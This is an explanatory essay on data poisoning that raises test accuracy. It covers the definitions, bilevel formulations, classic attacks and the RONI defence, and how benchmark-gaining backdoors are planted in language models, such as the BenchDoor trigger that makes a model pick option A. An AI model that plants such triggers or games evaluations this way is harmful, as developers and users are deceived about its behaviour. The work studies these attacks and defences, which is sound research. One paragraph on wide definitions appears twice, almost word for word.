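# Data poisoning that raises test accuracy: the idea, the motives and the evidence

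## What is data poisoning, and what would it mean for it to raise accuracy?

Data poisoning is the practice of deliberately adding or altering training data, the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, in order to change how the trained model behaves. Nearly all research on it concerns attacks in which an adversary corrupts part of the data to make the model less accurate overall or to make it commit a particular mistake. Researchers have paid much less attention to the possibility that altered data might raise a model's test accuracy. "Accuracy-increasing poisoning" is a fair description of this, but it is not an established term, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of poisoning that would settle whether this counts.

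### How a model learns from data

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "coat". Its parameters are adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using a training set, which is a collection of inputs paired with labels. Fashion-MNIST, a typical image collection, has a training set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. *Sharpness Aware Data Poisoning Leads to Flatter Minima that Generalize Better* (Murphy, 2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Edinburgh, uses Fashion-MNIST to test whether altered data can improve a model.

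The procedure needs a measure of how wrong the model currently is, called the loss. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss on an example is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

Training lowers the average loss through many small adjustments, or gradient steps. For each step the procedure draws a small batch $B$ of examples, computes the direction in which changing the parameters $\theta$ would raise the batch's loss fastest (the gradient), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. In slightly simplified form, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the step as

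$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i,\theta^{(t-1)}),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

The data enter this formula only as $x_i$ and $y_i$. Changing an example changes its gradient, and thousands of slightly different steps can lead to quite different parameters. If the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the other settings stay fixed, the final parameters depend only on the dataset $D$, and Sosnin and colleagues write them as $\theta = M(D)$. Anyone who controls part of $D$ can therefore influence $\theta$ without touching the training code.

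A low loss on the training set doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which neural networks fitted their training data perfectly even after the experimenters had randomised all the labels, but then failed on new data. Developers therefore keep a test set out of training (10,000 further pictures, in Fashion-MNIST). Test accuracy is the share of the test set that the model labels correctly. Many developers also hold back a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, so that they use the test set only for the final measurement.

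A model's loss can change without its accuracy changing. If the probability of the correct label rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss falls, but the model already had that example right, so its accuracy stays the same. Because gradient steps optimize the loss rather than accuracy, an adversary who wants to raise or lower accuracy has to do so indirectly.

### Adding, altering, and the poisoning budget

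The adversary can add new examples to the training set, or alter or delete existing ones. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost nobody has studied deletion.

Poisoning can alter the label, the input or both. In label flipping, the adversary leaves the inputs alone and attaches wrong labels, for instance by marking some spam messages as legitimate in a spam filter's training data. In clean-label poisoning, the adversary changes the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the label remains correct. Fendley and colleagues count an altered example as clean-label if a person would still give it the label it carries. Restricting the attacker to correct labels is often realistic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files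 to a shared platform but antivirus tools supply the labels. Clean-label poisoning is also harder to detect, since an inspector who checks labels against inputs will find nothing wrong.

The poisoning budget is how much the adversary may change. Sosnin and colleagues describe it with three numbers: the adversary may change at most $n$ examples, each feature of an input (such as a pixel) by at most $\epsilon$, and each label by at most $\nu$. Clean-label poisoning is the case $\nu = 0$, and label flipping is the case $\epsilon = 0$. They also allow a looser version in which the adversary replaces $n$ examples with anything. For an adversary who only adds data, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) expresses the budget as the share of all examples that are poisoned, $n_p/(n_{tr}+n_p)$, where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_{tr}$ is the number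 of clean ones. Adding 1,000 poisoned examples to 9,000 clean ones gives a budget of 10 percent.

For large language models, the number of poisoned documents may be a better measure than their share of the training data. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger) in both a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data. Outsiders can also gain control of small shares of very large datasets. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an adversary could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million web images, by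 buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

A larger share of poisoned data does not necessarily have a larger effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) claims that diluting poisoned data with other data can strengthen the poison's effect, at least in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset.

None of these budget figures comes from an attempt to raise accuracy. They concern planted behaviours, or how much data an outsider could get hold of. The fact that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model doesn't mean that 250 documents could make it noticeably better. Murphy, who wanted better models, altered the whole training set.

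### Definitions by harm, and a wider one

Most definitions of poisoning include harm, and many specify harm to accuracy. *Neural Trojans* (2017) says the objective of a poisoning attack is to degrade the learned model's accuracy as much as possible. Xie and Hu's *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes poisoning as something an attacker does "to degrade an AI model's performance". AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025), written for lay readers, defines it as teaching a model wrong lessons on purpose and compares it to slipping rigged flashcards into a student's study pile.

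*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) counts a poison as effective if adding it to clean data lowers test accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained on only the clean 5 percent of a dataset reached about 75 percent accuracy, and adding the poisoned 95 percent lowered accuracy by about 9 percent. By this standard, data that raised accuracy would be an ineffective poison.

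Other definitions require malice but include no condition on accuracy. Fendley and colleagues count an attack on a language model as poisoning if it makes the model "behave in a malicious way", and a model can do that while scoring very well on everything its owner measures. They also call the term "poisoning" underspecified. Some researchers use it only for changes to the data, while others also apply it to tampering with the training procedure.

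A wider definition, based on control over the model, often appears in the same papers as the narrow one. The survey by Zhao and colleagues mentions degraded accuracy and anomalous behaviour in its abstract, but its section on basic concepts defines poisoning as injecting crafted samples into the training set "with the intent of manipulating [the model's] behavior". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes poisoning as manipulating the data so that "standard learning procedures inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective". NIST defines poisoning attacks broadly as adversarial attacks during training, but the effects it lists are all violations of a model's availability (general degradation) or integrity (errors the attacker chooses).

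The wider definition is easiest to see in mathematical form. Sosnin and colleagues write the adversary's problem as

$$\max_{\tilde D}\; J(\tilde\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde\theta = M(\tilde D), \quad \tilde D \in \mathcal{T}(D)$$

This means finding, among all the altered datasets $\tilde D$ that the budget allows, the one for which ordinary training produces the model that scores highest on the adversary's objective $J$. The objectives they list are the usual harmful ones, and their worked example for $J$ is the number of errors on a test set. But the formula also allows other objectives. If $J$ is instead the number of correct answers, the same problem describes an adversary who wants the most accurate model possible within the budget. Murphy gives a similar statement for beneficial objectives, such as privacy and the reduction of bias. After training with algorithm $A$,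 the altered dataset $S'$ should make the objective $o$ no larger than the original dataset $S$ did: $o(A(S')) \le o(A(S))$.

This definition is so wide that it seems to include every effort to improve a dataset. A clerk who corrects wrong labels also deliberately alters training data to change the trained model. I think two features separate poisoning from such work in the cases researchers discuss.

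Such a wide definition seems to include every effort to improve a dataset. A clerk who corrects wrong labels also deliberately alters training data to change the trained model. An attack differs mainly in that whoever trains the model has not consented to the change and usually doesn't know about it. Where there is no attacker, the difference has to lie in the method. Murphy contrasts his alterations with ordinary data augmentation, in which developers flip or rotate images by the same rules whatever the dataset. His method computes a separate change for each image, based on how that change will affect the gradient. The distinction is not sharp, and some careful data curation is probably a borderline case.

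### What "higher accuracy" can mean

Suppose that altered data really have raised a model's test accuracy. What the gain is worth depends on the difference between population accuracy and a benchmark score. Population accuracy is the probability that the model answers correctly on a fresh example from the distribution $P$ that it will meet in use. A benchmark score is the share of correct answers on one fixed test set $T$. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the label that the model returns,

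$$a_P(\theta) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[h_\theta(x)=y\big], \qquad a_T(\theta) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} \mathbf{1}\big[h_\theta(x)=y\big]$$

Nobody can observe $a_P$ directly, but the score $a_T$ estimates it well if $T$ is a random sample from $P$ and had no influence on training. The two then differ only by chance. For a model with a true accuracy of 92 percent and a test set of 10,000 examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.27 percentage points. The difference can be far larger if the test examples have leaked into training or don't resemble the data the model will be used on, and a bigger test set of the same kind will not remove it.

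"Poisoning that raises accuracy" can therefore refer to three different situations. In the simplest, population accuracy itself rises. Murphy aimed for this when he changed the pixels of training images so that ordinary training would produce a model that did better on unseen images. Even this kind of gain is relative to $P$, so a model that gets better at reading one hospital's scans may be no better at reading scans from another hospital's scanners.

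Poisoning can also raise only the benchmark score. A supplier could reword the test questions of a well-known benchmark and mix them, with their answers, into a training dataset for sale. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, cite studies in which rephrased or translated test examples inflated scores much as the originals would. A model trained on the supplier's dataset may become slightly better in general, since these are real questions with correct answers, but its score will exaggerate the improvement. Much contamination of this kind is accidental, and then it isn't poisoning under any of the definitions above.

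Finally, data that raise the score can also teach the model a hidden behavior. In one of Wu and colleagues' BenchDoor attacks, a developer fine-tunes a model on supplied data and sees its score on a multiple-choice exam improve, but the model also learns to pick option A, whatever its content, when the option labels appear in an altered format. Wu and colleagues count a higher score on the released benchmark as a gain, whether or not population accuracy also improves. The developer in their scenario looks only at the benchmark score.

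### A small literature without a common name

Murphy's dissertation and the paper by Wu and colleagues make up most of the direct literature, and they have few terms in common. Wu and colleagues write about adversaries throughout. Murphy introduces poisoning as a technique that adversaries use to attack neural networks, but then uses the word to mean only the technique. His experiments have no adversary or victim, and he hopes the method will save computing power.

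Others have stretched the term too. The "poisoned" data in *Homeopathic Learning* mostly teach models harmless traits, such as answering in another language or favoring owls. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024) defines poisoning attacks as attempts to make models inaccurate, but uses poisoning to protect against people who try to reconstruct private data from a model.

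This looseness matters when interpreting the evidence. Researchers who alter a whole dataset, with full knowledge of the model and the training procedure, can show that data can steer training towards better parameters, but not that an outsider with a small budget could do the same unnoticed.

A method's name doesn't show which sense of "data poisoning" its author means. Murphy calls his method "sharpness-aware data poisoning", after the sharpness of a model's loss, which is how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Two years earlier, in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) had used almost the same phrase for an ordinary, damaging attack.

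## How does the aim differ from that of conventional attacks?

An adversary who wants a more accurate model has the same poisoning budget and training procedure as one who wants to ruin it. Mathematically, the two aims differ by a single term. The practical difference is larger, because some defences check whether data do harm.

### One problem with three objectives

Let $L(\theta;S)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a set $S$ of labelled examples:

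$$L(\theta;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)$$

The adversary's problem from Sosnin and colleagues can then be written as a bilevel problem, which means that one optimisation contains another:

$$\min_{\tilde D\in\mathcal{T}(D)} A\big(\theta^*(\tilde D)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\tilde D)\in\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\tilde D)$$

The condition on the right is the inner problem, in which the developer trains on $\tilde D$ and obtains the parameters $\theta^*(\tilde D)$. Real training only comes close to the minimum. In the outer problem, the adversary chooses $\tilde D$ from $\mathcal{T}(D)$, the set of altered datasets within the budget, to minimize an objective $A$. Evaluating a candidate dataset exactly would require training a model on it, so practical methods rely on approximations.

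The three aims correspond to three choices of $A$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{availability:}\quad & A(\theta)=-L(\theta;V)\\ \text{integrity:}\quad & A(\theta)=L(\theta;V_t)\\ \text{accuracy-increasing:}\quad & A(\theta)=L(\theta;V)\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is a set of held-out examples with correct labels, which the adversary uses as a stand-in for the test data. $V_t$ contains the inputs that the adversary wants misclassified, each paired with the intended wrong label. For a backdoor, these inputs carry the trigger. The minus sign means that an availability attack tries to maximise test loss, whereas accuracy-increasing poisoning tries to minimise it.

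*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, expresses conventional attacks as a common bilevel optimization problem. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) does the same, with an objective that changes from attack to attack. It lists lower accuracy, targeted errors and backdoors as typical objectives, but not higher accuracy.

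An adversary can also combine integrity and accuracy goals. An integrity adversary usually wants the model to keep working on ordinary inputs, so that nobody becomes suspicious. One way to write this is $A(\theta)=L(\theta;V_t)+\lambda L(\theta;V)$, where $\lambda>0$ sets how much the adversary cares about ordinary inputs. The second term is the accuracy-increasing objective. Such an adversary may be content to preserve accuracy, but could also try to raise it, as with the backdoors Wu and colleagues built, which came with benchmark gains.

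Someone who pursues only the third objective is less clearly an adversary. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) models poisoning as a game in which, for simplicity, whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker, and notes that the two would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned. The developer and the accuracy-increasing adversary both want lower average test loss, so any conflict between them must concern something that $L(\theta;V)$ leaves out, such as what happens to a small group of users, or who controls the model.

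### What the conventional attacks did

Some availability attacks need very little skill. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam compared with legitimate mail. Their attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. The victim correctly marks these as spam and retrains the filter on them, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When attack emails made up 1 percent of the training messages, they caused the filter to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. That percentage understates how much text the attacker added, because the emails were very long. At 2 percent of the messages, they held about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

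In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poisoned data to get past defences that remove suspicious examples. By adding 3 percent poisoned data, they raised the test error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron email collection from 3 percent to 24 percent. For a model that judges whether IMDB film reviews are favourable, the error rose from 12 percent to 29 percent. A developer with a clean test set would notice either increase.

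An integrity attack from the same year left almost no trace in the accuracy. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took a network already trained on general images and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. This reuse of an existing network is called transfer learning. They then tried to make the model misclassify one chosen picture by adding a single image to the training set. To make a fish pass as a dog, they computed the poison image $p$ as

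$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|g(x)-g(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $t$ is the target fish, $b$ is an ordinary picture of a dog, and $g(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish as the network represents it, and the second, with weight $\beta$, keeps it looking like the dog. A person would label $p$ "dog", correctly. But to fit that label, training has to move the boundary between the classes, and the fish ends up on the wrong side with it.

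Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 1,099 times, with each test image as the target in turn, and succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5 percent by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack always succeeded partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so the model could fit anything, including the poison. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poison images to reach a success rate of up to 60 percent.

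The results by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang and by Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the two aims clearly, but they are dated and a poor guide to what attackers could do to current models.

The terms for these aims have also changed meaning. Barreno and colleagues called an attack on a spam filter an integrity attack if it let spam through and an availability attack if it blocked legitimate mail. They therefore counted the "focused" attack, in which a company stops its rival's bid from reaching a customer, as an availability attack. Under the definitions common today, it is closer to an integrity attack, because the attacker wants one chosen error and the filter otherwise works.

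The attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. The dictionary attacker only had to know the language of the victim's mail. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew the network and its parameters but not the training data. Cinà and colleagues note that attackers who can't inspect the victim's model usually train a substitute on similar data, compute the poison for the substitute, and rely on the poison also working on the real model.

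| Aim | Objective | Victim | Visible symptom | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Raise test loss | The developer and most users | Accuracy falls on any clean test | Sometimes only the language of the data; more if the poison must get past a defence |
| Integrity | Lower the loss on chosen wrong labels | Whoever depends on the chosen inputs | Hardly any until a chosen input or trigger appears | The chosen inputs or trigger, and often the model or a close substitute |
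| Accuracy-increasing | Lower test loss | Possibly nobody; otherwise people whose losses the average conceals | Accuracy rises | A good sample of the data the model will meet, and how training responds to altered data |

The last row is partly inference, since Murphy's experiment had no outside adversary.

### Harm that test accuracy misses

Poisoning can do harm other than causing wrong answers on a test set, such as weakening privacy. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone took part in a medical trial. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is much easier for an attacker who can first add data to the training set.

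They explain the principle with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote among the $k$ most similar training examples. Suppose $k=3$. The attacker adds two copies of the target record, one with its correct label and one with a wrong label, and a slightly different record with the same wrong label. If the target was already in the training data, the three nearest examples are the three exact copies, and the correct label wins by two to one. If it wasn't, the third vote comes from the slightly different record, and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore tell from the classifier's answer whether the target was in the training data.

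The results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but a similar approach worked on them. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned examples to the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. An attacker who wrongly identified only 0.1 percent of non-members as members could then recognise 59 percent of members, up from 7 percent without the poison. They also point to differentially private training as a remedy, because it provably limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, even when the dataset contains poison.

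The loss in accuracy can be small. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, correctly labelled poison raised a standard membership inference score from 0.538 to 0.627, where guessing gives 0.5, while test accuracy fell from 93.9 to 92.4 percent. A developer might notice that drop by comparing the model with one trained on clean data, but most developers have no such model.

Poisoned data can also make a model fragile. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Poisoning*, altered training images so that a model would behave normally in validation but fail later, when its inputs were slightly disturbed. They alternated between training a model to do well on both the clean and the altered images, and adjusting the alterations to keep the loss low at each image while making it curve upwards as steeply as possible around that image. A model trained on such data can get an image right but fail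 on it once a little noise is added.

The claim of normal validation performance holds for only some of the results. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet18 network scored 72 percent whether or not its training data was poisoned, but poisoning shrank the smallest disturbance that could change its answer by about two-thirds on one measure. On CIFAR-10, poisoning lowered the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 89 to 75 percent, which a careful developer would probably notice. Random noise in the test images reduced the clean model's accuracy to 80 percent and the poisoned model's to 45 percent. The attacker in these experiments had access to the entire training set.

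Generative models can suffer similar damage. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, changed how often two features occur together without changing how often either occurs. Suppose that half the faces in a dataset smile and half wear glasses, with no connection between the two. An attacker can replace one smiling face without glasses and one unsmiling face with them by a smiling face with glasses and an unsmiling face without. The totals stay the same, but repeated replacements teach the model to associate glasses with smiling. Mohus and colleagues found that two image generators learned such associations while the standard measure of image quality stayed about the same.

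None of these attackers was trying to raise accuracy, but their results show that a model can score well on a test and still cause several kinds of harm. There is no obvious reason why a slightly better score would rule out those harms.

### A better average and a worse model for some users

Higher average accuracy can itself conceal a loss. Suppose that a model answers correctly for 90 percent of requests from every group of users. After poisoning, accuracy rises to 92 percent for 95 percent of users and falls to 70 percent for the remaining 5 percent. If everyone uses the model equally often, the new average is

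$$0.95\times 92\% + 0.05\times 70\% = 87.4\%+3.5\% = 90.9\%$$

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally. Out of 100,000 requests, the majority gets 1,900 more correct answers than before and the minority gets 1,000 fewer. The minority's error rate has tripled, but the developer sees overall accuracy rise by 0.9 percentage points. The model has improved on average, and the developer would have good reason to believe so, because on a test set of 10,000 examples the gain is about three times the standard error of a single accuracy measurement.

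If $q$ is the minority's share, $g$ the majority's gain and $\ell$ the minority's loss, the average rises whenever $(1-q)\,g>q\,\ell$. With $q=0.05$ and $g=2$ points, the minority could lose up to 38 points, falling from 90 percent to 52, before the average stopped rising. For a given majority gain, the smaller the minority, the more accuracy an adversary can take from it while still raising the average. This can also happen by accident, and a developer who looks only at the average couldn't distinguish an accident from an attack.

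### Why defences that test for harm let such data through

The clearest example of a defence that tests for harm is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters in 2008. It measures how each new training example affects accuracy and discards the harmful ones. In the fuller version by Barreno and colleagues, the defender starts with a collection of mail and decides whether to add a candidate message $z$ by the following procedure.

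1. Set aside a calibration set of ordinary messages from the initial collection. Barreno and colleagues used 50.
2. From the rest, draw several pairs of a small training set $T_i$ and a quiz set $Q_i$ with known labels. They used three pairs, with 100 messages in each set.
3. For each pair, train one classifier on $T_i$ and another on $T_i$ plus $z$.
4. Compare the two classifiers' accuracy on $Q_i$, and average the change over the pairs.
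5. Do the same for every calibration message, to learn how much an ordinary message changes accuracy.
6. Reject $z$ if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the median effect of the calibration messages.

With $a_{Q_i}$ for accuracy on the quiz set, $\theta_i$ and $\hat\theta_i$ for the classifiers without and with $z$, and $k$ for the number of pairs, the test is

$$\Delta(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[a_{Q_i}(\hat\theta_i)-a_{Q_i}(\theta_i)\big],\qquad \text{reject } z \text{ if } \Delta(z)<m-3s$$

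where $m$ and $s$ are the median and standard deviation of $\Delta$ over the calibration messages. Barreno and colleagues apply the test to spam and legitimate mail separately, and reject the message if either result is too low.

RONI worked very well against the dictionary attack, which Nelson and colleagues had designed it to stop. In their first small trial, with a validation set of 50 messages, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two. In the later experiments, RONI rejected every dictionary email.

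RONI missed most focused attacks, because each affects one future email that probably resembles nothing in the quiz sets. When the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI caught only 25 percent of the attack messages. It reduced the share of target emails sent to spam only from 86 to 66 percent. Shafahi and colleagues likewise argue that defences that measure the effect on performance don't work against their attack, because its poison barely affects performance.

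Data that raise accuracy make the adversary's task even easier. The threshold lies well below the effect of a typical example, so a candidate that improves quiz accuracy at least that much can't fall below it, whatever else it teaches the model. The calculation doesn't account for a hidden trigger, a privacy leak or a group of users missing from the quiz set. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) similarly points out that some data-cleaning methods assume that corrupt data affect test performance, which may not be true of poison.

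This conclusion applies to examples tested as RONI tests them, one at a time in a small training set. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) observes that poison may evade RONI if its examples have little effect individually but a large one together. Conversely, RONI could reject some altered examples because they lower accuracy when tested alone, even if the full set would raise it. The separate tests for spam and legitimate mail offer a little protection, since they would expose a gain on one class that came at the expense of the other, but they wouldn't expose harm to a small minority within both.

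A target-aware version, tRONI, measures a training example's effect on particular inputs that an attacker might want misclassified. It could catch an example that raised average accuracy while making the model misclassify one of those inputs. But the defender has to know the targets in advance, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out.

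A defender could also make the test two-sided and treat unusually large improvements as suspicious. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang describe RONI as rejecting examples that make the model significantly different, without mentioning a direction. But a two-sided test would also reject the most useful examples in the dataset, and an adversary could evade it by spreading the gain over many examples, each with an unremarkable effect.

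RONI's results include a small, real example of a higher average hiding a loss. With no attack under way, Barreno and colleagues trained a filter on 1,000 messages, then retrained it without the roughly 3 percent that RONI had rejected. The share of spam the filter recognised rose from 80 to 87 percent, but the share of legitimate mail it let through fell from 97 to 95 percent. If half the mail is spam, average accuracy rises from 88.5 to 91 percent. The defenders improved the average by altering the training data, but left people waiting for legitimate email slightly worse off.

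### What could still reveal the data

Some defences, such as outlier detection, look for unusual examples instead of testing for harm, so they might find altered data whatever its effect on accuracy. But outlier detection is not very dependable. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang got past several such defences, and an adversary who makes small changes to correctly labelled images produces few outliers.

Provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed them, is more promising. A developer with a trusted copy of a public dataset can compare another version with it and find every altered example. This would expose Murphy's images, because he changed a published collection.

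A defender without a trusted copy can perhaps use statistics from the clean data. Mohus and colleagues describe detectors of increasing power: one uses only the number of examples, one uses how often each feature occurs, and one uses how often each pair of features occurs together. Only the last could find their own attack, and it requires a lot of computation. Images of 784 pixels, the size used in Fashion-MNIST, have more than 300,000 pairs of pixels. Provenance also can't show whether a change was hostile, since a dataset with corrected labels differs from the original too.

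If a developer tests the model on new examples collected from the population after the training data are fixed, a gain that came from leaked test questions should disappear. A real gain in population accuracy will remain, and a hidden behaviour will go undetected if its trigger doesn't occur among the new examples. Varying the test conditions also helps, since He, Tian and colleagues' poisoned CIFAR-10 model performed far worse than the clean one once the test images contained noise.

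A developer can detect harm to a minority by reporting results by subgroup. In the invented example, a test set of 10,000 would include about 500 examples from the minority. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error for that group is about 2 points, so a fall of 20 points would be easy to detect. But the developer has to think of the group beforehand and be able to identify its members. A group that made up 0.1 percent of users would have about ten examples in the test set, and a change from nine correct answers to seven could easily be chance.

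## Why would an adversary want a model to be more accurate?

Making a model more accurate normally benefits its owner, so an adversary who does so must expect to gain in some other way. The table lists four possible motives and a fifth case that involves no adversary.

| Motive | Who acts, and what they control | What they gain | Who may lose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting poisoned data adopted | The maker of a dataset or benchmark, who controls its contents | A hidden behaviour in the developer's model | The developer and its users | Experiments show that it is technically possible, but not that developers would adopt the data |
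| Inflating a benchmark score | A developer or data supplier, who controls training data | Sales or prestige | Buyers and honest competitors | Experiments show that scores can rise this way; press reports allege deliberate cases |
| Earning more for data | A seller, who controls its own data | A higher payment | The buyer or other sellers | Follows from the payment rules; researchers have studied other ways of manipulating them |
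| Helping a rival company | Users, who control data they have generated | Pressure on a company they object to | That company | Simulations with ordinary, unaltered data |
| Saving on later training | The owner of a dataset, who controls all of it | Cheaper training runs | Nobody, if the method works | Small experiments |

### Getting poisoned data adopted

Poisoned data have no effect until a developer trains on them. An adversary could post them on websites and wait for a crawler to collect them. As Wu and colleagues point out, this makes the hostile source harder to see, but the adversary can't control whether the developer collects the data or whether the poison survives preprocessing. Publishing a dataset for developers to use avoids some of this uncertainty, but then developers need a reason to choose it.

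A conventional backdoor attack only preserves ordinary performance, which gives victims no reason to prefer the compromised version. The adversary in Wu and colleagues' scenario therefore also tries to raise the benchmark score, solely to attract victims.

Wu and colleagues' experiments show that one dataset can do both, but not that developers would adopt it. They acknowledge that adoption may also depend on the supplier's reputation, the cost and the developer's own policies. The available alternatives matter too. Wu and colleagues measure the gain against the developer's baseline, but a developer choosing between two datasets would compare them with each other. If a clean dataset from a well-known university improved the score just as much, the poisoned one would have no advantage.

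### Inflating a benchmark score

A developer can raise its own model's score by training on the test questions, then use the score to attract customers or attention. Wu and colleagues cite press reports alleging that some developers have done this deliberately to climb the rankings. Finding test questions in a training set doesn't prove that the developer put them there on purpose.

If the allegations are true, the developer is altering its own training data and misleading the people who rely on the score. Buyers get a weaker model than they expected, and competitors who kept the test questions out of training look worse than they should.

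A data supplier could have the same motive, and the developer may then be the one deceived. If a dataset adds ten points to a benchmark score but only one point to population accuracy, a developer who pays for ten points has overpaid, even though its model has improved slightly.

Outsiders often know too little to judge such cases. Wu and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with hidden questions. OpenAI funded the benchmark, but its creator, Epoch AI, disclosed this after OpenAI had announced its results. The case shows that people reading a benchmark score may not know about the developer's connection to the benchmark, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions.

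### Earning more in a data market

In a data market, sellers supply data to buyers who want to train models. Payments can depend on how much each seller's data improve the model, which gives sellers a financial reason to increase its accuracy.

*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) describes two payment rules of this kind. Leave-one-out compares the model trained on everyone's data with the model trained on everyone's data except seller $j$'s, and pays $j$ for the difference. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the seller's contribution over all possible groups of other sellers. For a single buyer, it is

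$$\phi_j=\sum_{\pi\subseteq S\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|\pi|!\,(|S|-|\pi|-1)!}{|S|!}\,\big[v(\pi\cup\{j\})-v(\pi)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of sellers, $\pi$ is a group of sellers that doesn't include $j$, and $v(\pi)$ is the value of the model trained on that group's data together with the buyer's own. The fraction is the probability that exactly the sellers in $\pi$ come before $j$ if all the sellers arrive in random order.

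Suppose that a buyer's model has a validation accuracy of 70 percent. Adding Ann's data raises it to 80, adding Ben's data raises it to 78, and adding both raises it to 84. Leave-one-out credits Ann with $84-78=6$ points and Ben with $84-80=4$. Under the Shapley rule, they receive

$$\phi_{\text{Ann}}=\tfrac12(80-70)+\tfrac12(84-78)=8,\qquad \phi_{\text{Ben}}=\tfrac12(78-70)+\tfrac12(84-80)=6$$

The Shapley credits add up to 14 points, the whole improvement. Leave-one-out gives less total credit because the two datasets partly overlap, and neither seller gets credit for what the other could have supplied.

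Now suppose Ben alters his data so that it raises accuracy to 81 on its own and to 87 when combined with Ann's. His Shapley credit rises from 6 to 9, while Ann's stays at 8. If the buyer pays a fixed price per point, Ben earns 50 percent more and the buyer gets three more points of accuracy. If the buyer divides a fixed sum between the sellers, Ann's share falls from 57 to 47 percent, although her data is as good as before.

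All this assumes the improvement is real. If Ben has seen the validation examples and included copies of them, validation accuracy may rise to 87 while population accuracy stays at 84. He would be paid the same as for a real improvement, since the payment depends only on validation accuracy.

This motive follows from the rule itself, but the attacks that researchers have studied mostly work differently. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes replication attacks, in which a seller duplicates its data before the valuation. Suppose two sellers have identical data, worth ten points whichever of them supplies it. The Shapley rule gives each seller five points. If one seller registers a second company and submits a copy under that company's name, the rule splits the ten points equally three ways and that seller collects two-thirds of the total, even though the buyer's model is no better than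 before.

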